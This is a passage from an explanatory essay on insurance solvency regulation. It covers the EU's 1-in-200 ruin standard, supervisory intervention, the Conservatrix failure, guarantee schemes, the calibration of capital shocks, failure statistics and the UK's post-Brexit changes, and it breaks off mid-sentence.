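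The other is that insolvency rarely leaves policyholders with nothing. Wakker and colleagues also asked 57 MBA students in Chicago about a policy that always pays 99% of any claim. On average, its buyer loses as much as the buyer of a policy with a 1% chance of paying nothing. The median student wanted a 5% discount for the first policy and a 50% discount for the second. The implied weight is therefore about ten times as high when the whole claim is at stake.

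A real insolvency falls in between: it is rare but usually leaves something for policyholders. At the EU's 0.5%, if a failed insurer pays 93 cents per euro as in the house example, the average loss is about 0.036% of a claim, roughly a twenty-eighth of the loss in the experiments at 1% risk. This assumes that insurers are no more likely to fail when their customers have claims. Insurers are more likely to fail after a hurricane, so a householder on the Florida coast faces worse odds.

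### From buyers' preferences to a solvency level

Few studies use evidence like this to work out the best solvency level. Eyre notes that British law required the FSA to publish a cost-benefit analysis with its proposed rules, but there is little analysis of the probability of ruin itself beyond the Commission's qualitative comparison. Zimmer and colleagues provide one estimate, but it is of the best level for an insurer's owners rather than for society.

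They fitted demand curves to their participants' answers and used them to model an insurer with no competitors and 181 potential customers. The insurer chose its price and promised one of the four levels of default risk. If its own funds weren't enough to keep that promise, it had to buy protection such as reinsurance, with a transaction cost of 20%. The table shows the results for an insurer that starts with €100 of capital. In the last column, it must sell at a price equal to expected claims.

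| Promised default risk | Customers at the best price | Best price | Value to owners | Value to owners at a price equal to expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | €131 | €3,785 | €303 |
| 1% | 36 | €110 | €2,659 | €272 |
| 2% | 31 | €99 | €1,958 | €209 |
| 3% | 29 | €78 | €1,214 | €136 |

The safest policy is the most profitable in both versions. Zimmer and colleagues concluded that telling customers about default risk could protect them effectively, because insurers would then make themselves safe. Their conclusion matches the theory of Rees and colleagues but is based on buyers' actual answers.

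The study is weaker evidence about a 0.5% default risk, because the model insurer can choose only whole percentages, so 0.5% is never compared with 0.1%. Safety also costs the insurer almost nothing in the main version, because it charges more than three times the expected claim and thefts are independent, so premiums alone nearly always cover its losses. Before buying any protection, the insurer that promised no default had only a 0.07% chance of failing. When premiums were limited to expected claims, safety cost more, and the advantage of promising no default over a 1% risk shrank from 42% to about 11%. Adding a yearly charge for capital and the risk of a hurricane that hits every customer at once could shrink it further. Zimmer and colleagues accept that no real insurer can afford complete certainty, and suggest that buyers would treat an insurer very close to it as free of default risk.

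Disclosure would also have to give buyers information they can interpret. In a preliminary study, the same researchers showed people Standard & Poor's description of a BBB insurer and asked them to guess its yearly default rate. The average guess was 8% and the median was 1%, while the researchers put the actual rate at 0.3%.

### Who agreed to the risk

Many people want a discount for a 1% default risk, yet they buy ordinary policies, all of which carry some risk of default. Wakker and colleagues point out that sellers rarely mention this risk, which creates an impression of certainty. Customers may never have thought about the risk, or may expect someone else to cover the loss, so sales of ordinary policies don't show that they accept a 0.5% risk.

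This weakens the FSA's appeal to the principle that consumers should take responsibility for their decisions, because a buyer can't take responsibility for a risk she doesn't know about. The Lawyer's *Command and control* reported that a panel representing consumers had warned, before the FSA published its 2003 paper, that the public might expect more than regulation could deliver. The paper was partly meant to correct those expectations. Years later, amid anger over bankers' bonuses, Insurance Times still doubted in *The FSA's message is not being heard* that politicians or the public had understood. In *Reasonable expectations, (un)reasonable assumptions, and banking regulation*, the law professor Peter Cartwright argued that the FSA had relied on questionable assumptions and that bank customers can sometimes legitimately expect a rescue.

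Better information wouldn't help people who never choose an insurer. When a driver injures a cyclist, the driver's insurer owes the cyclist money, so the PRA counts the cyclist as a policyholder. The same goes for a worker whose employer has liability insurance. Neither received a lower premium in return for the risk that the insurer fails. Even someone who chose carefully may end up with a different insurer, because regulators sometimes protect policyholders by transferring their policies.

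One reply is that legislators consented on everyone's behalf, as they do when they set a speed limit that exposes pedestrians to a risk none of them individually accepted. In the 1999 debate on the law that governed the FSA, the Treasury minister Alan Milburn told Parliament that the regulator had no duty to guarantee that failures would never happen. But Parliament approved only an "appropriate" degree of protection and left the regulator to decide what that meant. The case that EU lawmakers consented to 0.5% is stronger, because they wrote it into the directive, although the Commission hadn't told them what a stricter standard would cost or prevent.

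Another reply is that people would agree to the risk if asked. The German experiment gives this some support. Of the 168 people who wanted insurance, 129 named a price for every policy, including the one with a 3% default risk, so most people will evidently accept some risk if the discount is large enough. The reply works for the driver if competition passes the savings from lower capital on to her, but not for the cyclist, who gets no discount.

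Eliminating the risk would not necessarily help the cyclist either. If insurers had to hold far more capital, motor insurance would be more expensive, and more people might drive without it. A cyclist hit by an uninsured driver may be worse off than one facing a 0.5% chance that the driver's insurer fails. The cyclist's lack of consent is therefore a reason to give their losses more weight, but not infinite weight.

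A capital requirement can't apply that higher weight to the cyclist alone, because the insurer's failure affects both the driver's claims and the cyclist's. To better protect people who had no choice, a regulator must either make the insurer safer for everyone, at every customer's expense, or give those people a better chance of being paid after it fails.

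## What happens when an insurer runs short of capital

European supervisors try to act while an insurer that has lost capital can still pay every claim. They intervene when its own funds fall below the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), and gain stronger powers if those funds fall below a lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR). If the insurer fails anyway, other rules determine who takes over its policies and who bears the loss.

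### From the first warning to the loss of a licence

The table combines two articles of the Solvency II directive, from EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement* and *Non-Compliance with the Minimum Capital Requirement*. Each time limit starts when the insurer observes the shortfall.

| Insurer's position | What it must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below either level, or at risk of it within three months | Tell the supervisor | Immediately |
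| Below the SCR | Submit a recovery plan | 2 months |
| Below the SCR | Restore its capital or reduce its risk | 6 months, or 9 with an extension |
| Below the MCR | Submit a short-term finance scheme | 1 month |
| Below the MCR | Restore its capital or reduce its risk | 3 months |

Suppose the house insurer, with an SCR of €30 million, has only €24 million of capital left. It can raise €6 million from investors, or buy enough reinsurance to lower its SCR to €24 million. EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on supervisory practices and expectations* (2021) told supervisors to start acting before a breach, when they see a risk of one in the next three months.

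Article 129 of the directive calibrates the MCR to value-at-risk at an 85% confidence level over one year. An insurer holding exactly that much would have a 15% chance of insolvency within the year, thirty times the chance at the SCR. The directive also keeps the MCR between 25% and 45% of the SCR and sets a minimum in euros.

How much warning the two levels give depends on the shape of the loss distribution. The table below uses the normal and heavy-tailed distributions from earlier, for an insurer that starts the year with exactly the SCR and takes no action until the year ends.

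| | Normal losses | Heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
| MCR as a share of the SCR | 40% | 25% (the floor) |
| Chance of ending the year below the MCR | 6% | 0.9% |
| Chance of ending the year insolvent | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of insurers below the MCR that are already insolvent | 1 in 12 | More than half |

With normal losses, the supervisor usually finds an insurer below the MCR while it can still pay everyone, but heavy-tailed losses often take the insurer past both levels at once. More frequent checks help if the losses build up over the year, but not if they come from a single event.

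If the insurer misses the three-month deadline, or its finance scheme is clearly inadequate, the supervisor must withdraw its licence. The insurer then can't sell new policies, but it still owes money on the old ones. It may go into run-off, paying claims on existing policies until the last one ends. Many healthy insurers also choose run-off. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS20/24* (2024), about 20% of the insurers it regulates are in run-off. Or another insurer may take over the policies, along with assets to back them. If neither happens, a liquidator sells the assets and divides the proceeds, with policyholders ahead of most other creditors.

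### Why a one-year test can protect a forty-year promise

The pension saver whose insurer had an 18% chance of failing within forty years would lose money only if the insurer failed and nobody restored its finances or moved her policy to another insurer in time.

Suppose a terrible year leaves the insurer's assets barely equal to its technical provisions at the yearly revaluation. The risk margin should then be enough to pay another insurer to take over the policies, and the saver's pension continues with a company that holds the full SCR. The first insurer needed enough capital to survive one year and then hand over its policies, rather than to survive forty years.

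This depends on an accurate valuation and on a buyer willing to accept the price. In the earlier example, a 5% cost of capital gave a risk margin of about €3 million. If investors wanted 10% after a financial crisis, a buyer would need about €6 million, and the failed insurer would be about €3 million short even though it had covered its technical provisions.

A crisis that hits every insurer makes this worse, because the companies that would normally take over the policies are also short of capital. The directive therefore lets supervisors extend the SCR deadline by up to seven years if EIOPA declares an exceptional situation, such as a market crash, a long period of low interest rates or a major catastrophe. Insurers must report every three months and lose the extension if they make no significant progress.

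A longer deadline makes sense in a general crisis because insurers that all had to sell shares or raise money within six months would drive prices down and deepen one another's losses. But policyholders bear more risk in the meantime. An insurer with half its SCR and normally distributed losses has about a 10% chance of insolvency within a year. The 0.5% standard is therefore weakest in a general crisis, when policyholders have the fewest alternatives.

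### The failure of Conservatrix

Conservatrix, a Dutch life insurer, had just over 71,000 policies and technical provisions of about €800 million. According to *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Conservatrix* (De Nederlandsche Bank, 2020), published by the Dutch central bank and insurance supervisor, Conservatrix had sold policies that guaranteed relatively high payouts plus a share of the profits on its mortgage loans. It was uncertain whether the loans would earn enough to cover these benefits.

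The supervisor classed Conservatrix as a problem case in 2009, pressed for better risk management from 2010 and appointed an administrator in 2014, but Conservatrix went on selling policies until 2015. An independent committee later found that earlier and firmer action might have changed the outcome, as the finance minister told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022). The committee also blamed the owners, who ran the company and resisted the supervisor.

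In May 2017 a court approved the forced transfer of Conservatrix's shares to Trier Holding, ultimately owned by the American businessman Greg Lindberg. Conservatrix received new capital and reinsured part of its policies with Colorado Bankers Life, an insurer in Lindberg's group. Trier also promised more money if Conservatrix's capital stayed below 135% of the SCR for six months. Conservatrix's capital was soon above the legal requirement again.

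Conservatrix's recovery now depended on other companies that Lindberg owned. In April 2019 American prosecutors charged Lindberg with bribery, and in June a court-appointed receiver took control of Colorado Bankers Life. Conservatrix could no longer count the reinsurance in full, and its capital fell below the SCR. In December the receiver repudiated the reinsurance contract, and Trier refused to provide the money it had promised.

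In March 2020 Conservatrix reported its position at the end of 2019. *Intrekken vergunning Conservatrix* (De Nederlandsche Bank, 2020) records that its own funds were −327% of the MCR. Because its own funds were negative, Conservatrix was already insolvent at the date of its first reported MCR breach, so the MCR had given no warning.

Conservatrix missed its deadlines for meeting the SCR (6 May) and the MCR (4 June). The supervisor delayed withdrawing the licence while the company looked for a buyer, but any sale would have required large cuts to policyholders' benefits. The finance minister refused public support. On 8 December 2020, more than eleven months after the MCR breach, a court declared Conservatrix bankrupt and the supervisor withdrew its licence.

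Policyholders kept receiving payments, but at a reduced rate. Eerste Kamer (2021), a document from the Dutch senate, gives the first rate as 70% of the insured amount, a deliberately cautious estimate. The bankruptcy trustees later raised it to 80%. On 1 January 2023 another insurer, Waard Leven, took over the policies on terms that the minister set out in a second letter, *Brief van de Minister van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023):

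- Policyholders kept 90% of the benefits they had already built up, and those who had received less got the difference.
- They lost the guaranteed return on premiums they had yet to pay.
- They lost their right to future profit shares.

Waard's British owner had agreed to put £35 million of capital into the business, according to Chesnara's *Acquisition of Conservatrix* (2022).

A 10% cut, calculated on the technical provisions, is roughly €80 million, or €1,100 per policy. If every insolvency cost policyholders 10%, a 0.5% yearly chance of insolvency would cost them an average of 0.05% a year. This average leaves out the two years of uncertainty and the lost guarantees, which probably mattered most to people with many premiums still to pay.

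The committee asked whether a cut in benefits had already become unavoidable by the time of the 2017 rescue. The supervisor had treated any cut as virtually out of the question, and Lindberg's group offered to take over without one. If a cut was already unavoidable, the supervisor postponed a loss it should have accepted, although nobody can say whether a cut in 2017 would have been smaller. A regulator may accept in principle that some insurers will fail and still find it hard to accept a particular failure. Tweede Kamer (2026), a record of parliamentary questions, reports that in February 2026 a court rejected the former owner's attempt to reopen the transfer.

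### Guarantee schemes

A guarantee scheme could have covered the 10%, but the Netherlands had none for these policies. The minister also ruled out compensation from public funds. She argued that compensation would set a precedent, and that brokers who expected a rescue would look for the cheapest policy without checking whether the insurer was sound.

Besides paying claims, guarantee schemes can help keep a failed insurer's policies running, for example by paying another insurer to take them over. In draft advice to the European Commission, EIOPA (2026) reported that some EU countries have no scheme, while others have schemes that cover only certain products or only their own residents. Finland's scheme covers only compulsory non-life insurance, according to Finance Finland's *No need to set up an EU-wide insurance guarantee scheme*.

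The differences matter most when an insurer sells abroad. FWU Life, based in Luxembourg, reported in July 2024 that it had breached the SCR and the MCR, according to its supervisor's *Echec du plan de rétablissement* (Commissariat aux Assurances, 2025). Its recovery plan failed, and a court ordered its liquidation on 31 January 2025 (EIOPA, 2025). Public reports say it had about 250,000 policyholders, with policies worth about €300 million. Local schemes did not cover those who had bought from FWU in other countries, although they would have covered similar policies from a domestic insurer. FWU's policyholders may still recover their money from the liquidation.

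Policyholders fared differently in other cases. When the Romanian insurer Astra failed, guarantee schemes played a key part in limiting losses. When the Danish insurer Gefion failed, some customers had no cover and had to wait for the insolvency proceedings. National measures kept the Italian life insurer Eurovita from failing, and its policyholders lost nothing.

People who never chose the insurer also have some protection. EU motor insurance law lets people injured in road accidents, such as the cyclist in the earlier example, claim compensation when the driver's insurer becomes insolvent. EIOPA has advised that an injured worker should be able to claim from a scheme even if the employer is too large to qualify.

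In September 2026 EIOPA (2026) recommended minimum EU standards for the policies whose loss would cause the greatest hardship. It also wanted common rules on when a guarantee scheme must step in and how quickly it must pay. The Commission has not yet proposed a law. Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, argues that solvency rules already protect policyholders well and that new standards would be premature. Consumer groups disagree. BEUC's *Insurance Guarantee Schemes* (2026) points out that someone whose health has worsened may struggle to replace lost health insurance, and that a refund wouldn't solve this problem.

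Guarantee schemes have the same weakness as transfers. The surviving insurers can easily share the cost of one small failure, but if many insurers fail together, fewer are left to cover more claims.

### Planning for failure

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/1 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives authorities a common procedure called resolution, in which they take charge of a failing insurer instead of leaving it to ordinary bankruptcy. Member states must apply it from 30 January 2027, according to Lexgo's *EU has adopted the Insurance Recovery and Resolution Directive (IRRD)* (2025).

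An authority can use resolution only if the insurer is failing or likely to fail, no private solution would prevent this in time, and the public interest requires it. An insurer meets the first condition if it has breached the MCR and has no reasonable prospect of recovery. The authority can then sell the business without the shareholders' consent, move policies to a temporary insurer under public control, or close the company to new business and let its existing policies run off. Shareholders bear losses first, then other creditors in order of rank. Authorities may reduce policyholders' claims only as a last resort, and nobody may end up worse off than in an ordinary bankruptcy.

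Conservatrix didn't qualify for resolution because the Dutch supervisor found that resolving it wasn't in the public interest. The new directive makes protecting policyholders one of four equal objectives of resolution, so a similar insurer would have a better chance of qualifying, though it could still go into bankruptcy if that protected policyholders equally well. Insurers doubt that the directive adds much to Solvency II, and in October 2025 they asked the Commission to "stop the clock", according to Agence Europe's *Insurance Europe calls for pause in implementation*.

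The United Kingdom has tried to get insurers to leave the market before they fail. Since 30 June 2026 most British insurers have had to keep a Solvent Exit Analysis, a plan for closing down while they can still pay their debts. In *Insurance Supervision*, a letter to insurers' chief executives, Truran and Khan (2026) asked what resources an exit would need, what obstacles it would face and whether customers could find similar cover elsewhere. Insurers must update the analysis at least every three years and write a more detailed plan once an exit becomes a reasonable prospect, according to Milliman's *Solvent exit planning for insurers*.

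Each insurer must also identify the least money it would need to leave the market in an orderly way. That amount may differ from the SCR and the MCR. An insurer whose customers leave after a rating downgrade may have to start its exit much earlier than a motor insurer. The regulator introduced the rules because insurers had often discovered the obstacles to an orderly exit only after they began to close.

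Some insurers objected that failures were already rare. Others pointed out that most of the British guarantee scheme's recent insurance costs came from companies that the rules don't cover, based in places such as Gibraltar. The government has separately proposed a resolution regime for insurers that are large or whose cover is hard to replace, and for cases where several insurers fail at once. Such a regime could keep policies in force until buyers returned, but policyholders, other insurers or taxpayers would still bear any losses beyond the failed companies' capital.

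## Whether a 1-in-200 loss can be estimated, and how often insurers fail

EU law sets the probability of ruin at 0.5%, but the size of a 1-in-200 loss still has to be estimated. Supervisors have estimated it from a few decades of data, and reasonable methods give very different answers. Counting insurer failures does little to show whether the estimates are right, because most insurers hold more capital than the law requires, supervisors often intervene before an insurer fails, and failures tend to come in groups.

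### From a percentage to a fall in share prices

Most insurers calculate their SCR with a standard formula. The law sets a shock for each type of risk, and the insurer works out how much of its own funds the shock would destroy. For shares, the basic shock is a 39% fall in price, according to Bauer and Huggenberger (2022), in *Option-Implied Solvency Capital Requirements*. The EU's supervisors had advised 45%. CEIOPS's *Solvency II Calibration Paper* (2010) sets out their method for shares listed in developed countries:

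1. They took the daily values of MSCI World, an index of share prices in 23 developed countries, from 1973 to 2009.
2. For each day, they calculated how much the index had changed over the previous year. That gives roughly 9,000 yearly returns, most of which overlap.
3. They found the return that only 0.5% of the others fell below, which was a loss of 44.25%.
4. They compared it with the answer from a normal distribution, a loss of 39%, and rejected the normal distribution because it understates extreme falls.

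Most members of CEIOPS supported a 45% shock. A minority wanted 39%, and one country wanted 32%, the figure from an earlier trial of the rules. The table shows how often falls larger than each of these shocks happened in the data, and how often they would happen if yearly returns followed a normal distribution with the index's average and standard deviation.

| Shock | Larger falls, normal distribution | Larger falls, yearly returns 1973–2009 |
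|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1 in 67 | Slightly more than 1 in 40 |
| 39% | 1 in 190 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 40 |
| 45% | 1 in 510 | Slightly less than 1 in 200 |

The shock in the law is therefore close to a 1-in-200 event only under the distribution that CEIOPS rejected. In CEIOPS's data, falls larger than this shock were at least twice as common as a 1-in-200 event.

The 9,000 returns are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 36 separate years. The chance that 36 independent years include even one 1-in-200 year is about one in six. The ten worst returns all ended between October 2008 and March 2009, so they all come from a single crash, in which the index lost about half its value. The estimate also depends on the choice of index, since the same method gave a loss of 53% for European shares and 39% for Pacific ones.

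CEIOPS then proposed adjusting the shock by up to ten percentage points, down when share prices are below their recent average and up when they are above it. With a basic shock of 39%, an insurer could face a shock of only 29% after a crash. Like the longer recovery deadlines in a general crisis, this should prevent forced sales. CEIOPS justified the adjustment by its effect on markets and didn't argue that a 29% fall becomes a 1-in-200 event once prices have dropped.

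### Adding the risks together

An insurer that has a figure for each risk must combine them. The standard formula uses

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j \rho_{ij}\,\mathrm{SCR}_i\,\mathrm{SCR}_j}$$

where $\mathrm{SCR}_i$ is the capital needed for risk $i$ alone and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between risks $i$ and $j$. The correlation is 0 for two unrelated risks and 1 for two that always rise and fall together. This is the square-root formula from the S&P example. The table extends that example, with charges of €30 million and €40 million, to intermediate correlations.

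| Correlation | Combined requirement (€ million) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 55.7 |
| 0.5 | 60.8 |
| 1 | 70 |

Regulators set the correlations between risks with even less evidence than they have for the individual shocks. If two risks are unrelated, both produce a 1-in-200 loss in the same year only once in 40,000 years. Correlations from ordinary years may also be misleading. Heath and colleagues point out that many links between risks appear only in extreme events. A major earthquake, for example, could bring huge claims, bankrupt the reinsurers meant to share them and disrupt the markets the insurer has invested in.

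Even with the right correlations, the formula may not give a 99.5% standard for the whole company unless losses follow a normal distribution. Two unrelated risks with the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier each need capital of 14.1, and the formula gives 20 for both together. The chance of a combined loss above 20 is about 0.62%, or 1 in 160. Bauer and Huggenberger note that EIOPA has tried to correct for this through its choice of correlations. The correlations in the standard formula are therefore partly measurements and partly allowances for the formula's own errors.

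### How far off the estimates could be

A 1-in-200 loss is easier to estimate for shares than for insurance claims, because shares have daily prices going back decades. An insurer that wants to know how much its claims vary gets one new observation a year. Heath and colleagues wrote in 2009 that an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market had at best 16 years of data.

They imagined an insurer whose routine claims cost 50% of its premiums on average, with a standard deviation of 50%. An actuary who calculates the standard deviation from 16 years of results will get an answer between 40% and 60% only about a third of the time, and is just as likely to get one below 30% or above 70%. These odds imply a skewed distribution, with many years of low claims and a few of very high claims. If claims were normally distributed, the estimate would fall between 40% and 60% about 73% of the time.

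An error of that size greatly changes the chance of ruin. Suppose the true standard deviation is 50%, and an insurer sets capital at 2.58 times the actuary's estimate, the right multiple for a 1-in-200 standard if losses are normally distributed. Whatever the estimate, the insurer will report that it meets the standard. But if the estimate is 30%, it has only 60% of the capital it needs, and its yearly chance of ruin is about 6%, or 1 in 16. If the estimate is 70%, the chance is about 1 in 6,400.

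The 16 years may not be comparable either, since the insurer will have changed what it sells and how it handles claims. Actuaries must also decide whether to include disasters from before the insurer entered the market. Including them can double or triple the extreme losses in the model. Some actuaries are told to leave out events such as the attack on the World Trade Center because "it can never happen again". Heath and colleagues call this kind of modelling "at least as much art as science", and doubt that a more complicated model would be more accurate.

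If the 36 yearly returns are independent and normally distributed, a rough calculation puts the 1-in-200 fall in shares at 39%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 52%. The true uncertainty is larger, because nobody knows the shape of the distribution. All three of the shocks that CEIOPS's members supported lie inside the interval, so the members could reasonably disagree about the number, and 36 years of data weren't enough to show which shock was right.

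Bauer and Huggenberger tried to get around the shortage of past data by using option prices. An option that pays out if share prices collapse within a year costs more when investors think a collapse is more likely. Investors also pay extra for this protection, so the researchers adjusted the prices to remove that premium. They calculated the 99.5% VaR for each month from 2006 to 2019. For large eurozone companies, it ranged from 38% in 2006 to 62% during the financial crisis, and averaged 48%.

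This range reflects real changes in the risk of a crash over time, rather than a margin of error. But the basic 39% shock was near the bottom of it. Methods based on past prices also disagreed with one another. Some gave lower estimates than the options did during crises, while another usually gave higher ones. Bauer and Huggenberger quote Mittnik, who warned in 2016 that CEIOPS's use of overlapping years would probably lead to "inaccurate, biased and, over time, highly erratic capital requirements".

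### Frezal's objection

Many insurers merged and replaced their computer systems in the late 1990s, so in 2017 they had only about 15 years of records. An actuary typically takes ten or so observations, finds the curve that fits them best and extends it to the 1-in-200 point. Frezal sees this extension as a deeper problem than the shortage of data and argues that nothing justifies it, because small variations and disasters can have different causes.

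He uses a stock market crash as an example. If shares fell by 50%, panic might spread until they had lost at least 80%, or the authorities might suspend trading and pump money into the economy, so that prices never fell much further. An 80% fall is fairly likely under the first scenario and almost impossible under the second. Both scenarios fit the same record of ordinary years, so fitting a curve to that record can't show which is right.

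The calibration paper contains an example of what he fears. CEIOPS had data on euro interest rates from 1997 and sterling rates from 1979. For its 1-in-200 fall, it suggested cutting the current rate by a set percentage or by one percentage point, whichever was larger, but never below zero. Within a decade, many euro interest rates were negative, which the scenario had ruled out. In 2018 EIOPA itself found a "severe under-estimation of the risks" in the interest rate shocks.

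Frezal reports that defenders of the calculations call them imperfect but "better than nothing". A stronger defence is that the 1-in-200 figure can serve as a common yardstick even if it isn't a true frequency. If a 39% fall in share prices were really a 1-in-80 event, every insurer would still have to survive the same fall, so a supervisor could tell that an insurer with 150% of the requirement is safer than a similar one with 110%.

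This works for insurers with similar risks, but not when the errors differ from one risk to another. Bauer and Huggenberger found that option prices implied a 1-in-200 fall in ten-year interest rates almost twice as large, on average, as the official one. For shares in large eurozone companies, the implied fall was only about a fifth larger. A life insurer exposed to falling interest rates could therefore look as safe as one exposed to falling share prices while being much more likely to become insolvent. Insurers would also have a reason to take on whichever risks the formula underestimates.

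A regulator who relies on the yardstick defence also gives up the claim in the directive's preamble that ruin will occur no more than once in 200 cases. The regulator can then say that one insurer is safer than another, but not how safe either is. Publishing the margin of error alongside the requirement would be more honest, and is close to what Frezal recommends.

He goes too far in saying that nothing about a 1-in-200 estimate is falsifiable. Testing one insurer's estimate would take thousands of years, but a supervisor can test the estimates of thousands of insurers as a group by watching them for a single year.

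### Counting failures

EIOPA has kept a database of failures and near misses among European insurers since 2014. It counts an insurer as failed if it is no longer viable and has no reasonable prospect of recovery, if its policyholders lose money, or if it needs outside funds. A near miss is an insurer that recovered without policyholder losses or outside funds, but wouldn't have survived in its existing form without the supervisor's intervention.

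EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018) covered 180 cases from 1999 to 2016: 87 failures, 73 near misses and 20 cases that were still open. By EIOPA's 2021 report of the same title, the database had grown to 219 cases, most from before Solvency II. Policyholders lost something in 30% of the failures, usually after any payment from a guarantee scheme. A guarantee scheme or the taxpayer had to put in money in 33% of the failures.

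These figures can't give a European failure rate. EIOPA first asked each country for its five most "economically significant" cases, and national supervisors decided which cases qualified. The 87 recorded failures work out at about five a year, which would be 0.5% of 1,000 insurers. Europe has far more than 1,000 insurers, so the recorded rate is lower, but nobody knows how many failures are missing from the data.

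The American figures, which count impaired insurers, are more complete. Two AM Best reports cover them: *US Property/Casualty Impairments in 2024 Fell Sharply* (2026) for non-life insurers, and *US Life/Health Insurance Industry Sees Impairments Halved in 2024* (2026) for life and health insurers.

| Type of US insurer | Impairments, 2000–2024 | Average per year | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
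| Property and casualty | 433 | 17.3 | 13 | 1 |
| Life and health | 198 | 7.9 | 10 | 5 |

The *2025 Property and Casualty Ratios Mean and Median*, from the association of American state insurance regulators (NAIC), covers 2,647 property and casualty companies. At an annual failure rate of 0.5%, about 13 of them would fail each year. Thirteen companies failed in 2023 and one failed in 2024. If the number of companies was about the same throughout, the average rate over the 25 years was 0.65%. This resembles the EU's figure of 0.5% only by coincidence, since American capital rules don't aim at any stated probability.

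Worldwide counts of insurer failures are still changing as researchers find more cases. PACICC, a Canadian guarantee scheme, listed about 547 failures in the first edition of its catalogue in 2023. The third edition listed 965 for the years 2000 to 2024, according to Insurance Portal's *A lack of insurer failures should not lead to complacency*. Insurance Business' *Insurance News* (2026) put the total at 1,273 in September 2026. Most of the additions must be old failures that earlier editions had missed. Counts also depend on how failure is defined. The third edition listed 503 failures in the United States, whereas AM Best counted 631 impairments there over the same years.

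### Why the counts say little about the 0.5%

The 0.5% applies to an insurer that holds exactly the SCR, and few do. Gerken (2023) reported in *Insurance Stress Test 2022 feedback* that 16 British life insurers together held 162% of their requirement. With that much capital, an insurer's yearly chance of ruin would be about 1 in 66,000 if losses followed a normal distribution and 1 in 520 if they followed the heavy-tailed distribution. Among 2,000 such insurers, one would fail about every 33 years in the first case and almost four would fail each year in the second. Either rate could be consistent with an accurate SCR, so a low failure count doesn't show that regulators have calculated it correctly.

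Supervisors also prevent some failures. Of the 160 closed cases in EIOPA's first report, 46% were near misses. If supervisors rescued the same share of all insurers that would otherwise fail, a failure rate that would be 0.5% without intervention would appear as 0.27%. The real share could be higher or lower, because national supervisors chose which cases to report and may have preferred to report their successes.

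Other failures have causes that the capital requirement was never meant to cover. The two most common in EIOPA's first report were incompetent managers or staff and poor internal control. The most common financial cause was a mistake in valuing technical provisions, like the wrong best estimate in the house insurer example. Of the 115 American property and casualty impairments for which AM Best identified a cause, 25 involved fraud or alleged fraud. A failure rate above 0.5% could therefore mean that the shocks are too small or that too many insurers have dishonest managers.

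Failures also cluster in time. About 37% of the life insurers in EIOPA's first report got into trouble in 2008 or 2009, compared with 15% of the non-life insurers. An even spread over the 18 years would have put 11% in any two years. In a KPMG study of seven large EU markets over thirty years, described by Insurance Times, most non-life failures came in the early 1990s, after a surge in claims for asbestos, pollution and health hazards. Failures became fewer and smaller after 2004, when Britain introduced its 99.5% standard. The new rule may have helped, but the worst of the asbestos losses had also passed.

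PACICC found that more than 65% of failures worldwide came in clusters, often after long calm periods. A quiet decade is poor evidence of safety, particularly in a small market. If a country has ten insurers, each with an independent 0.5% chance of failing every year, the chance that none fails in thirty years is 22%. EIOPA's *Advice on Minimum Common Standards for Insurance Guarantee Schemes in the EU* (2026) warns that countries that have had no major failure for decades may conclude that they don't need a guarantee scheme.

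### What evidence would count against 0.5%

Suppose a supervisor could observe insurers that all started the year with exactly the SCR and received no help. Each insurer observed for one year is a firm-year. If failures were independent, about 600 firm-years with no failures would be enough to reject a failure rate of 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level. If some insurers failed, the number of firm-years needed would depend on how far the true rate was from 0.5%. The table shows roughly how many firm-years would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

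| True yearly rate | Firm-years needed | Years needed with 2,000 insurers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,300 | Less than 1 |
| 0.25% | 4,000 | 2 |
| 0.6% | 34,000 | 17 |
| 1% | 1,800 | About 1 |

All these figures are too optimistic because insurer failures cluster. If insurers fail in groups of ten, the supervisor needs about ten times as much data, so detecting a true rate of 1% would take 18,000 firm-years. In the extreme case, one financial shock would ruin every insurer at once. Each calendar year would then count as a single observation, however many insurers there are, and ruling out an annual failure rate of 0.5% or more would take about 600 years without a collapse.

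Few insurers hold exactly the SCR, so counting only failures would discard most of the evidence. A supervisor could instead record every insurer's SCR at the start of each year and count how many insurers' own funds had fallen by more than that amount by the end. If an insurer with twice the required capital lost 110% of its SCR, it would still be solvent, but the loss would count as a breach. If the SCR is accurate, about one insurer in 200 should have a breach each year, however much capital it holds.

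The supervisor would have to remove the effects of dividends and new capital, allow for managers who cut their risks during a bad year, and keep losses from fraud separate from those that the SCR covers. EIOPA's database can't support this test, because it records only insurers already in trouble, but supervisors collect the necessary figures every year. Solvency II began in 2016, so 2,000 insurers would have provided 20,000 firm-years by the end of 2025, with about 100 breaches if the SCR was right. If there had been 300, spread across different years and types of insurer, the SCR would almost certainly be too low. If all 300 had come in one year, they might be the result of a single rare shock.

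Supervisors could get more data by testing smaller losses. A model that estimates a 1-in-200 loss also estimates a 1-in-10 loss, and about 200 of 2,000 insurers should exceed their 1-in-10 loss each year. If a model gets that loss badly wrong, its 1-in-200 estimate deserves little trust. Passing this test wouldn't show that the model is right about disasters, though, because, as Frezal argues, they may have different causes from the losses of ordinary years.

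## The United Kingdom's decision to accept more risk

After leaving the European Union, the United Kingdom relaxed the capital rules it had inherited from Solvency II. Before the main change took effect, the governor of the Bank of England told Parliament that the change would raise the yearly chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.6% for a life insurer holding the minimum capital. The government went ahead without proposing a new percentage, and the official standard is still 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

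The dispute concerned insurers that pay pensions, including many pensions taken over from employers. Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, made the regulator's case in a July 2022 speech, *Solvency II* (Woods, 2022). He estimated that more than eight million policyholders relied on these insurers. The Treasury and the PRA, which is part of the Bank, both wanted to cut the insurers' risk margin. They disagreed about whether to tighten another rule, the matching adjustment, at the same time.

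### A smaller risk margin

Under the new British rules, a life insurer's risk margin (the amount that would pay another insurer to take over its policies) is

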